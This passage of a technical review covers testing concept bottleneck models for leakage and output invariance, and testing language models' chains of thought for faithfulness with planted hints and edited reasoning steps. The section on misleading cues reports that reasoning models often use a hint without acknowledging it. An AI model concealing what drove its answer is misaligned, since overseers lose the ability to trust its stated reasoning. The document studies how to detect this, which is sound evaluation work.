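In a bottleneck, a change of background can reach the output only through the concept scores, so it makes sense to test the scores directly. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* for concepts that occupy a known part of the image. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that suffices to predict the concept. A score that measures only its concept shouldn't change when pixels outside that region do.

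Raman and colleagues' first experiment used artificial images with one to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent of one another, so looking at one could not help a network classify another. They left a concept's region of the image unchanged and searched for the change elsewhere that moved the concept's score the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average in every network they tried, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. All of these networks had 100% concept accuracy.

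A search like this can end at an image that no camera would produce. Such an image shows that output invariance fails across all possible images, but it is weak evidence about ordinary ones. So they also compared real images from the data. For each image, they looked for another with the same true value of a concept but the most different score. After training on half of the available combinations of concepts, this difference was only 0.06 on the images with eight shapes, and 0.14 on photographs of birds and of everyday scenes. Whether a model counts as invariant therefore depends heavily on the range of changes the checker specifies.

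Comparing real images also has weaknesses. Two birds with black tails still differ in the shape and position of their tails, so some of the difference comes from inside the region. And because the measure takes the largest difference, a single mislabeled image can inflate it.

The masking test is closer to what a checker could run in practice. Raman and colleagues blacked out either the region of an unrelated concept or, as a control, the concept's own region, and measured how far the score moved. They compared a standard CBM with concept embedding models, probabilistic CBMs and label-free CBMs. Probabilistic CBMs represent each concept by a random vector to capture uncertainty, and label-free CBMs get their concepts from a language model instead of human labels.

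| Photographs | Model | Shift, own region masked | Shift, other region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

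The probabilistic CBM's scores on birds hardly respond to either mask. Hiding the relevant part moves them by only 0.008, and hiding an unrelated part moves them by 0.007. Without the relevant part as a control, the second result would make the model look excellent.

In one example, a model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail after the tail was masked. Raman and colleagues explain that the models infer it from the head or body. They also show theoretically that when concepts are strongly correlated, a predictor can predict one concept with low error using only others. As with leakage between concepts, this doesn't necessarily break output invariance, because the colours of the head and body are also in the vocabulary.

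Raman and colleagues are hopeful about the newer kinds of model, partly because they see a larger gap between the two masks for the probabilistic CBM than for the standard CBM on everyday scenes. The gap is larger as a ratio (3 compared with 1.5) but smaller as a difference (0.016 compared with 0.049). The paper also lists masking values for the artificial shapes, although Raman and colleagues say they left this test out for them. If those values are right, the standard CBM did best, with shifts of 0.500 and 0.052, while the concept embedding model responded almost equally to both masks (0.380 and 0.355). Yet the standard CBM did worst in the search for the worst possible change, so doing well on one input test doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

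### Editing the concept scores

In a concept test, the checker sets a score by hand and passes it to the predictor. For the apple with scores of 0.9 for "small" and 0.8 for "round", setting "round" to 0 should lower the total from 1.7 to 0.9 and change the answer to "no". If the total falls only to 1.5, another path carries most of the information about shape.

Espinosa Zarlenga describes such interventions as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. People also use them to give a model information. For instance, a radiologist could set "bone spurs" to 1 before the model processes the X-ray. The usual measure is whether accuracy improves as people correct more concepts.

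However, a concept test doesn't establish output invariance, even if every response is exactly as predicted. Suppose a model adds the two scores, then subtracts 0.3 if a separate path detects grass. On a lawn, the apple's total is 1.4. Setting "round" to 0 lowers it to 0.6, the same 0.8 drop as on the table. The grass lowers both totals by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal its effect. Barbiero and colleagues call this kind of response "consistency" and ask for it in models that have a residual.

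Combining the two tests fixes the problem. The checker sets all the concept scores to fixed values, then changes the input and observes the output. If the output changes, the input must have affected it through a path other than the scores. In this model, the total would drop by 0.3 when the grass appears. A pure bottleneck always passes because its output depends only on the scores.

For a pure bottleneck, it is more useful to make edits that only confirm what the model already got right. In the earlier example, the model's score for "round" was 0.9 for red objects and 0.8 for green ones. If its predictor answers "red apple" above 0.85, setting the score to 1 for a round green apple changes the answer to "red apple", even though the user has only confirmed that the apple is round. The answer was expected to stay the same, so the edit has exposed leakage. Critics of leakage raise the same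 objection with the example of the doctor who corrects a tumour grade. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model can leak and still respond well to edits if its training includes interventions.

The edited values should also be similar to those the predictor was trained on. If the scores for round objects normally lie between 0.5 and 0.8, a score of 1 is outside that range, which may itself cause an odd response.

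#### When the output does not respond

An output that stays the same when someone edits a score may have several causes:

- The concept may be irrelevant to the label, in which case the model is right to ignore it.
- The total may be too far from the threshold for one edit to change the answer.
- Another concept may be enough by itself. If the rule is "small or round", removing either property from a small, round object changes nothing.
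- The information may reach the output by another path.

Only the last cause breaks the requirement. Recording the total as well as the answer rules out the second cause, and editing concepts in pairs helps with the third. Editing all the scores together gives the strongest result. If no combination of scores changes the answer, but the model gives different answers for different photographs, those answers must depend on something other than the scores.

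An output that responds to changes can also mislead. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts of several image classifiers with random strings of letters or with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on a set of 100 image classes stayed above 85%. These models compute each concept score as a weighted sum of the image's features and each output as a weighted sum of the scores, so each output is itself a weighted sum of the features.

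For example, suppose the features are a and b, and two meaningless concepts have scores s1 = 2a + b and s2 = a + b. The predictor can recover both features, because s1 − s2 = a and 2s2 − s1 = b. It can therefore compute any weighted sum of a and b, whatever the concepts are called.

Tapli and colleagues conclude that such a model ignores its concept layer. That slightly overstates the result, since the output still depends on the scores, even though the choice of concepts makes no difference. If the score for a random string is edited, the output will change just as the predictor's weights imply, and the model will pass the concept test. Tapli and colleagues propose that researchers routinely compare relevant with irrelevant concept sets. This is a useful check on a method for building models, but each comparison requires training a new model, so it doesn't test the one already in use.

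### Explanations that should stay the same

An older line of work tests the explanation instead of the output. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, start with a model whose output is known to be invariant under certain changes and require its explanations to be invariant or equivariant under the same changes.

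Their example is a classifier for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Shifting the recording in time, with the end wrapping around to the beginning, doesn't change the heartbeat or the model's answer. How the explanation should respond depends on its type. A list of the training examples that most influenced the answer should stay the same, which is called explanation invariance. So should a list of concepts, because the shift doesn't make any concept appear or vanish. A highlight on the most important part of the signal should move with the signal, which is called explanation equivariance.

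Crabbé and van der Schaar measure invariance and equivariance by averaging scores over all the changes. For invariance, they compare the explanation of the changed input with the original explanation. For equivariance, they first apply the same change to the original explanation. A score of 1 means complete agreement. Suppose a signal has four readings, only the second matters, and the explanation correctly highlights that reading wherever it moves. Of the four possible shifts, counting the shift by zero, only one leaves the highlight where it was. The explanation therefore scores 1 for equivariance but only 0.25 for invariance, so judging it by invariance would wrongly make it look bad.

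Some common explanation methods do fail when tested with the right measure. For a picture of a T-shirt, Crabbé and van der Schaar show a transformation that leaves the model's predicted probability unchanged but alters Gradient SHAP's importance map. They also find that averaging explanations over the transformations improves the invariance of any method.

The 2026 work uses the same mathematics of symmetries but applies the requirement to the output rather than the explanation. A result for one doesn't carry over to the other. In the T-shirt example, the output is stable but the explanation is faulty. The reverse occurs if a classifier changes its answer on grass while the accompanying text still reads "small and round". That text is invariant, but it hides the classifier's violation. The output and explanation are closely linked only in a CBM, because the scores that serve as the explanation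 also determine the output.

### Misleading cues in a prompt

A language model's chain of thought can hide a violation in the same way. Changing the text also avoids the problem with the Qwen2.5 gradient result, where it was unclear what the gradient of an explanation was.

Researchers often insert a hint into a question, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this test. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and each hint points to a wrong answer, so a switch to that answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. The questions are open-ended because, on a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that switched to a wrong option at random would pick the hinted one a third of the time. A second language model then judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. The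 faithfulness score is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the chain of thought acknowledges that influence.

This score measures the explanation, while output invariance depends on how often the answer switches. If one model switches on 50 of 100 questions and admits using the hint in 25 of those cases, its faithfulness score is 50%. If another switches on only 2 questions and doesn't admit using the hint in either case, its score is 0%, but it comes much closer to ignoring the hint. A report should therefore give both the faithfulness score and the switch rate.

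Whether a switch is a violation depends on what users want the model to consider. If the answer should depend only on the question, any influence from the hint is a violation. If users want the model to consider expert opinion, the hint is part of the vocabulary, and the only fault would be hiding its influence.

Hidden influence seems to be common. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines where a hint takes effect, since it might cause one plainly illogical step or slightly bias many steps. To distinguish these, the paper restarts the model many times from different points in its chain of thought and compares the distributions of final answers.

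Checkers can also test the factors named in a model's explanation instead of adding a cue of their own. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factors cited as decisive in a chain of thought and observes whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If a model writes that it rejected a loan because of the applicant's low income, raising the income in the prompt should change the decision. This works like a concept test, because the expected response comes from the explanation.

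### Edited steps in a chain of thought

A checker can also keep the question the same and edit the reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) lists the common edits: inserting a mistake, removing a step, stopping the reasoning early, or rephrasing a step, possibly in a way that distorts it. If the answer changes, the edited step counts as causally important.

Jia and Mu inserted errors on a large scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google, produced 21,238 such continuations for school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH). A second language model sorted them by what happened to the error:

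| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Silently ignored | Openly corrected | Led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often the error affected the answer. This fits earlier findings, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

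The last column is reliable, because two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the error had led to a wrong answer. The boundary between ignoring and correcting an error is much less certain. Silently ignored errors made up between 4% and 89% of the remaining cases, depending on the instructions to the judging model. The distinction matters because a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has responded to the edited step even though its answer stays the same.

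Jia and Mu's figures suggest that the type of edit can matter more than the 0.8% of explained variation they attribute to it. They attribute 98.8% to the difficulty of the task. In BBH's multistep arithmetic, changing numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, while edits to the wording did so in at most 24.2%.

#### Does the answer follow the reasoning or the last line?

Many studies give a model a complete chain of reasoning with an error in it and ask for the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that this can measure the model's reliance on a stated answer rather than its reasoning. Solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and most of the apparent importance of the final steps came from that line. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters by 76 percentage points. After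 only the answer line was removed from the solutions, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

He also combined correct reasoning with a wrong final line. Several models with about 7 billion parameters copied the wrong answer, and their accuracy fell to 2% or less. The effect was weaker in larger models, with a 14-billion-parameter model following the wrong line 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1%.

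These results concern how models read a finished chain, usually one they did not write. When Garcia examined models as they wrote their own chains, fewer than 5% of the answers were settled early. Jia and Mu's experiment largely avoids this problem because it deletes everything after the altered step. Some of their edits stated a wrong answer outright, but within each set of questions the different kinds of wording edit had broadly similar effects.

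Garcia recommends three controls: measure accuracy with the question alone, check where the chain states the answer, and corrupt each part of the chain in turn. The question-only control checks whether the information could have come by another path. If a model solves 95% of the questions without any chain, high accuracy after corrupting the chain may only mean that the model solved them again without relying on it.

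That is one reason to be careful in interpreting a result from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). On 486 medical questions, removing any single step from the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6-R changed its answer less than 2% of the time. The steps may have no effect because the answer comes straight from the question, or they may overlap, like "small or round" above, so that the remaining steps make up for the one removed. The paper uses "decoration" only for reasoning that neither improves accuracy nor contains a necessary step, and "scaffolding" for reasoning that improves accuracy although its steps are interchangeable. Removing several steps together, and comparing the result with answers given without any reasoning, would help to distinguish the two.

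None of these edits tests output invariance directly, because inserting an error or removing a step changes the content of the explanation. To test it, a checker would reword each step, confirm with readers that the meaning is the same, and let the model continue. If the answer changes more often than it does between repeated runs on the original text, it depends on something in the wording that readers don't take from it.

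## Deciding whether a violation matters

A model can fail a check because it uses something it shouldn't, or because its list of concepts omits something the task needs. Suppose the photographs show apples and tennis balls. Size and shape can't separate them, so a classifier that succeeds must be using something else, such as the smooth skin of an apple, which most people would accept, or the grass around it. Either one breaks output invariance if the list contains only "small" and "round", and the failed check doesn't show which one the model uses.

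### Naming the extra information

To find out what the model uses besides the listed concepts, a checker can collect photographs that have the same concepts but get different answers, and ask people how they differ. The part of the output's gradient that lies outside the concept space may also suggest missing concepts. The checker then adds a candidate concept to the vocabulary and repeats the check on the same model. If the violation disappears, the model may be using that concept.

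Adding a concept to the vocabulary can reduce a violation even if the model ignores that concept. Suppose half of the small, round objects are apples and half are tennis balls, with 90% of the apples on grass and 90% of the tennis balls indoors. A model answers "apple" whenever it detects grass. These objects all have the same concepts, but the model's answers have an entropy of 1 bit. Adding "smooth" to the vocabulary lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, more than halving the violation, but only because most of the smooth objects lie on grass. Adding "on grass" instead lowers it to 0. If every apple lay on grass and every tennis ball indoors, either concept would lower it to 0, and the checker would need photographs of apples indoors to find out which one the model uses.

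Someone who knows the domain has to decide whether information is acceptable by judging whether its connection to the label will hold where people use the model. Passing the repeated check and predicting the label aren't enough, because "on grass" does both. In a supermarket, smooth skin would still separate apples from tennis balls, but grass would be useless.

An expert can accept that a piece of information is reliable evidence and still reject it as a basis for decisions. For example, an applicant's postcode may help to predict whether a loan will be repaid, but a lender may refuse to use it because it can stand in for ethnic background.

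Sometimes nobody can name what the model uses. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for missing concepts by comparing human-labelled concepts with the representations of large pretrained models. A missing concept can make the relationships among the known concepts inconsistent, which they call frustration. They report that they detected frustration in language and vision tasks, and that adding the missing concept brought the model's representation closer to human reasoning. This comparison can indicate that a list of concepts is incomplete, but an expert still has to decide whether the model should use the missing concept.

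### What a missing concept costs

If the expert accepts the extra information, the model needs it, and forbidding its use will cost accuracy. The limit follows from the fact that no computation can add information about the label, known as the data processing inequality. Barbiero and colleagues derive it for a model that starts from an internal representation. With the whole input X in its place, it reads

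I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X),

where Y is the correct label, C the concepts computed from the input, and Ŷ the prediction of a model that uses only those concepts. The gap on the right is what the concepts miss. The gap on the left is what the predictor fails to use, for example because it is a weighted sum and the label depends on the XOR of two concepts.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of fruit, distinguished by two independent properties, size and texture. Plums are small and smooth, kiwis small and rough, honeydew melons large and smooth, and pineapples large and rough. The label has 2 bits of entropy, and a photograph that shows both properties provides both bits. If "small" is the only concept, I(Y;C) is 1 bit. The model can narrow a small fruit down to plum or kiwi, but it has to guess between them, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

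| What the predictor receives | Bits about the label | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 25% |
| Size | 1 | 50% |
| Size, and a texture signal that is right 90% of the time | 1.53 | 90% |
| Size and texture | 2 | 100% |

The third row shows how to interpret a suspiciously good result. If a model with the single concept "small" reaches 90% accuracy, at least 0.53 bits of information about the fruit must have come from something other than the true concept. Adding "smooth" to the concept list raises the highest accuracy the model can legitimately reach to 100%.

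Fewer bits don't always mean lower accuracy. The concept "is a plum" carries only 0.81 bits, but it also allows an accuracy of 50%, because a predictor with one yes-or-no concept can give at most two different answers, and each kind of fruit makes up a quarter of the photographs.

The loss in performance can be much larger for language models. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. The model that predicted the next token from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model of similar size. Perplexity expresses uncertainty as roughly the number of equally likely next tokens, so this gap means at least 3.3 extra bits of uncertainty per token.

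### The case for useful leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this loss of accuracy makes some leakage desirable. Complete lists of concepts are rare, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need. Pretrained models can generate lists automatically, but classifiers built on them are still less accurate than unrestricted networks, so those lists must be incomplete too. If people won't accept a large loss of accuracy, the missing information has to reach the predictor some other way.

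Leakage of this kind is "benign" if the extra part of the representation contains what the concepts miss about the label, and if the information about each concept is in the part that people change when they correct that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga penalizes the model during training for errors it still makes after receiving the true values of all its concepts.

The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A Hybrid CBM, which adds unlabelled numbers to the concept scores, was trained with 500 such numbers and the new penalty. It identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for a CBM whose predictor had learned from the true concepts and so had little opportunity to exploit leakage. The two models recognized the concepts almost equally well. The Hybrid CBM also did better overall when people corrected concepts.

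This is good evidence that a model can leak, be accurate and still respond to corrections. But missing concepts explain only part of the difference of almost 26 points. The stricter model's predictions also depended on its own mistaken concept scores, while the Hybrid CBM could use its extra numbers to compensate for such mistakes.

Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models rely on the same concepts. For each species, the Hybrid CBM and the stricter model shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted concepts. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a Hybrid CBM trained without the penalty shared only 2.01.

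That comparison doesn't show how much the 500 extra numbers contribute together. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 1, the 500 extra numbers each have a weight of 0.2, and all of them vary independently and by the same amount. None of the extra numbers would make the top five, but together they would account for 80% of the variation in the weighted sum.

Another argument is that critics hold leaky models to an unfair standard. Espinosa Zarlenga writes that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the correct label. A model that answers "plum" for every small fruit is wrong about all the kiwis, but "small" completely explains its answer, and a user can always predict it. The concept just doesn't explain which fruit is really there. Information invariance is a requirement on the model's answers,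 so by this standard the inaccurate model is more interpretable than the leaky one.

### The case against it

Most researchers in the field regard leakage as a defect. Sinha and Zhang's *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labelled concepts, and lists unpredictable responses to corrections as a separate limitation.

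One worry is that the extra information may be a shortcut, such as the grass. Makonnen and colleagues treat leakage as an instance of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that happens to predict the label in its training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern as legitimate and doesn't try to refute it, arguing that shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is true, but people choose a bottleneck partly to block shortcuts, and leakage makes them possible again. The accuracy of 73.31% can't show whether the model relies on a shortcut, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and may contain the same shortcuts.

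The other worry is that correcting a concept can make the output worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proves that this can happen even when leakage comes arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions for being benign. The proof uses two fair coin flips, a known concept C and a hidden factor U, and a label equal to C + bU for some number b above 1. Besides its score for C, the model stores an extra number that is 0 if U matches the score and 1 if it doesn't. The predictor recovers U by comparing this number with the score.

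If b is 3, C is 1 and U is 0, the correct label is 1. Suppose the model wrongly scores C as 0. Its extra number is then 0, because the score matches U. The predictor correctly recovers U = 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. If a user then corrects the score to 1, the extra number remains 0, so the predictor computes U as 1 and outputs 1 + 3 = 4. The output is now off by 3, so the user's accurate correction has tripled the error.

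In this construction, though, the correction never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The model was already wrong in every case where the user had something to correct, and the correction only makes the error larger. That matters a great deal if the output is a drug dose, but not if it is the name of a bird and all mistakes are equally bad. Espinosa Zarlenga had also warned in June that no property of the representation alone can guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the predictor.

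Verghese and colleagues ran experiments closer to what users would encounter. They drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts for the bird photographs, trained Hybrid CBMs on each set, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.0198 without the penalty and lowered it by 0.0019 with the penalty. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was higher at some stage than with no correction, so a user who stopped there would, on average, have made the predictions worse.

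The finding that 91.2% of orders have a harmful stage is less serious than it sounds, because each order has 49 intermediate stages and a stage counts as harmful if the average loss rises at all. The largest rise at an intermediate stage averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm from full correction in the models without the penalty. An additional training objective reduced this average to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

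It's also unclear how much of this harm comes from leakage. All the models in the comparison were Hybrid CBMs, and Verghese and colleagues point out that partial corrections can cause trouble even with a complete list of concepts. If a user corrects the colour of a bird's breast but not the closely related colour of its underparts, the predictor may receive a combination that never appeared in training. In a model with extra numbers, those may also no longer match the corrected concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that correcting a concept usually leaves these numbers unchanged even when they are correlated with it. The evidence does link harm to missing concepts, since harmful orders were more common in both the artificial data and the bird photographs when the concepts left more of the label unexplained.

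Models that limit extra information seem to behave better when users correct their concepts. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained with a penalty on such information gained accuracy with every additional group of corrected concepts. The paper takes this as a sign of minimal leakage, but leaky models can also respond well to corrections, so the gains don't establish that. Models with hard concepts started at much lower accuracy and improved slowly when users corrected only a few concepts. Removing as much information as possible is therefore not the best policy for a user who has time for only two or three corrections.

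### Which side is right for which use

If the only aim is accuracy and the list of concepts is incomplete, the defenders of leakage are right. The inequality limits the accuracy of any model that uses only the listed concepts, and the bird experiment shows that the loss in accuracy can be large. The remaining task is to test the model on data from a different setting, where shortcuts are likely to fail.

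Leaky models can still respond to human corrections, but a model that improves when all its concepts are corrected may get worse when only some are. A hospital that expects its doctors to check three concepts per patient should test corrections of one, two and three concepts, chosen as doctors would choose them. Correcting concepts in random order is a poor substitute, because a doctor will look first at the concepts that seem wrong or important.

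The critics have the stronger case when an auditor has to establish what a decision depended on. A Hybrid CBM's list of active concepts can be accurate and still omit the reason for its answer. The model's high accuracy doesn't help the auditor either, since the classifiers that Tapli and colleagues built on random strings were also accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, which is true if users know they are partial. But an auditor can't use a partial list of influences to rule out any influence from an applicant's postcode.

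### Choosing a tolerance

Few trained networks will pass every check exactly, so someone has to decide how large a violation is acceptable. Suppose that changing an irrelevant detail of an image changes 1% of a model's answers. If the model sorts 10,000 holiday photographs into albums, about 100 may end up in the wrong album, and the owner can move them back. If it uses scans to recommend treatment for 10,000 patients, about 100 may receive a different treatment for a reason that their doctors can't see. A limit of 1% might be tolerable for sorting photographs, but it would be reckless for recommending treatment.

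The limit on violations should depend on the harm they could cause. If the hospital can accept at most one unexplained change in 10,000 patients, the limit is 0.01%. By the rule from the previous section, showing with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit would take about 30,000 tests without a single change. If nobody can run that many, the hospital can have a doctor review every recommendation, which makes each violation less harmful and justifies a higher limit. The checker should fix the limit before seeing the results, because people can make almost any figure look acceptable afterward.

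Which quantity to limit also depends on how the model is used. An auditor needs a limit on how often the answer changes while the concepts stay the same. A person who corrects the model's concepts needs a limit on how often a true correction makes the output worse, and by how much. A limit on leaked bits can't replace either one.

#### Averages that hide a group

A small average violation can come from a large violation for a few people or inputs. Suppose 2% of the photographs show apples at night, and a new background changes the model's answer for half of these but for none of the other photographs. The average violation rate is 1%, but it is 50% for anyone who uses the model only at night.

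An average can also hide harm to some images if others improve enough to offset it. If a correction lowers the loss by 0.1 for 95% of images and raises it by 1.5 for the other 5%, the average falls by 0.02. Verghese and colleagues define a correction as safe if the average loss doesn't rise, so this one would count as safe. Their bird experiment showed an average improvement of 0.0019, but predictions for a few species could still have become much worse.

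Reporting each important group separately solves part of the problem, but each group then needs enough examples. To support a 1% limit on the failure rate for night photographs, a checker needs to test about 300 of them without a failure. If 2% of photographs are taken at night, a random sample would need about 15,000 photographs to include that many, so collecting night photographs on purpose takes far less work.

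Testing many groups creates false alarms. If the true failure rate is 1% in every group and the checker tests 100 groups of 30 photographs each, three or four groups will probably show at least two failures by chance. Two failures in 30 photographs is a rate of nearly 7%. She can retest those groups with new photographs before concluding that the model treats them differently.

When inputs are too rare for these methods, a checker can create examples by editing photographs, though editing brings its own risks, or she can exclude such inputs from the claim and have a person decide those cases. Excluding them only works if the system can recognize them. For example, a camera's clock can help enforce a limit to photographs taken in daylight, but a limit to photographs without unusual backgrounds would require another model, which would also need checking.

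## Building models that satisfy the requirement

If an apple classifier must not depend on grass, its builders have to keep information about grass from reaching the output or train the model to ignore it. Some methods guarantee output invariance for every input, while others only reduce violations on the training data. The strict guarantees often reduce accuracy, because the concepts may miss information that the task needs. Some recent designs try to recover the lost accuracy.

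### Leaving out input features

The simplest method is to give the model only a few inputs. Output invariance holds exactly, for changes of any size, if these inputs are concepts that people share, such as the patient's age and blood pressure in the earlier tree example.

The method doesn't work on photographs, for the same reason that trees working on pixels fail. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* extends that objection to additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature.

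Leaving out a feature also doesn't remove its information if another feature predicts it. Suppose a lender deletes the applicant's postcode but keeps the branch where they applied. If there are two equally large districts and the branch matches the district 90% of the time, the branch still provides 0.53 of the original 1 bit of information about the district. The model is invariant to changes in the postcode alone, but its decisions may still follow the district.

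### Rounding the scores and training the predictor separately

For images, concept scores take the place of selected features, and it is hard to stop them from carrying information beyond their concepts. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes every detail except which side of the cut-off it is on. Suppose grass lowers the score for "round" by 0.3. An apple with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.6 and still counts as round, so the grass has no effect. An apple with a score of 0.7 drops to 0.4, which rounding turns into a drop from 1 to 0. Rounding therefore removes the effect in clear cases but makes it larger in borderline ones.

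The loss of accuracy depends on how well the concepts predict the label. Almudévar and colleagues compared a standard CBM with two variants that pass on hard values, one that predicts the concepts one after another and one that models how they vary together. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, the standard CBM reached 73.8% accuracy and the variants 68.9% and 62.3%. On photographs of animals, all three models were within about two points of each other.

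Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. As a compromise, Lockhart and colleagues use dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, and leave it on when the model is in use. They run the encoder many times on the same input, round each result and average the votes. If seven of ten runs classify the object as round, the predictor receives 0.7. On the artificial data where nobody could determine the concept for one class, this raised accuracy from 52% with hard scores to 95%. On other data, where the concept was useless for predicting the label, accuracy stayed at 50%, as it should. Soft scores reached 86% there through leakage, and averaging the dropout runs without rounding still gave 84%. But the share of votes is also a soft number, so it can carry extra information about inputs near the cut-off, where the votes are split.

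Builders can also change what the predictor learns from. In joint training and sequential training (where the encoder learns first), the predictor learns from the encoder's scores. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concepts and receives the encoder's scores only when the model is in use, so it can't learn that 0.9 means "round and red" while 0.8 means "round and green".

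Independent training prevents the model from learning such a code, but the output can still depend on leaked information. A predictor trained on true concepts might well learn the apple classifier's sum and threshold, and grass would then still change the answer by lowering the score for "round". The predictor also cannot learn which scores are unreliable. If the encoder recognizes "round" correctly only 60% of the time, the predictor will use its score as if it were always right.

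### Penalizing information beyond the concepts

Almudévar and colleagues try to remove the extra information from the scores themselves. They train their minimal CBM toward the minimality condition introduced earlier, I(Zj;X|Cj) = 0. This quantity can't be computed directly for a large network, so they derive an upper bound on it and train the model to reduce that bound.

The encoder first has to become random. For an input x, it computes a number fj(x) and adds noise with a variance of 1, so the score zj follows a normal distribution around fj(x). The information to be removed is then an average over all inputs:

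I(Zj;X|Cj) = E[D(p(zj|x) ‖ p(zj|cj))].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 only if they are the same. Here it compares the distribution of scores that one image can get with the distribution of scores across all images with the same concept value. If every round object has the same distribution of scores, the divergence is 0 and the score contains no information about the object beyond its roundness.

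The second distribution is unknown, because it depends on all possible images of round objects. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a distribution q that they choose themselves. This changes the average by a known amount:

E[D(p(zj|x) ‖ q(zj|cj))] = I(Zj;X|Cj) + E[D(p(zj|cj) ‖ q(zj|cj))].

Because a divergence is never negative, the left side is at least as large as the information, so reducing the left side limits the information.

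For a yes-or-no concept, they let q be a normal distribution with a variance of 1, centred on g(cj) = 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. The divergence between two normal distributions with this variance is half the squared distance between their centres. Leaving out the constant factor, training then minimizes

task error + β × concept error + γ × Σ (fj(x) − g(cj))²,

where β and γ are weights and the sum runs over the concepts. The complicated requirement has become an instruction to give all round objects a score near 3 and everything else a score near −3.

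Suppose the encoder computes 3.5 for an apple on a table and 2.5 for the same apple on grass. Each number is 0.5 away from its target, so the divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits. If all round objects behave like this, the score can carry at most 0.18 bits about the background. This limit holds only if the noise stays on when the model is in use, because without it the predictor could tell 3.5 from 2.5 every time.

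The fixed targets also make concept interventions simpler. To mark an object as round, a user enters a value near 3, similar to those used to train the predictor. In an ordinary CBM with unbounded scores, users usually enter the 95th percentile of that concept's scores, which may also carry other information.

#### What the penalty achieved

Almudévar and colleagues tested three penalty strengths on five sets of images. The table compares a standard CBM with the strongest penalty. "Extra information" is their uncertainty reduction ratio for properties that help predict the label but are not among the concepts.

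| Images | Extra information, CBM | Extra information, penalty | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in varying positions | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Ten kinds of object | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two sets, the penalty worked as intended. Accuracy fell to about the level possible with hard scores, which shows how much the CBM had relied on other information. Concept accuracy stayed at 100%. Even the weakest penalty removed all measurable information about properties unrelated to the label, such as the orientation of the 3D shapes.

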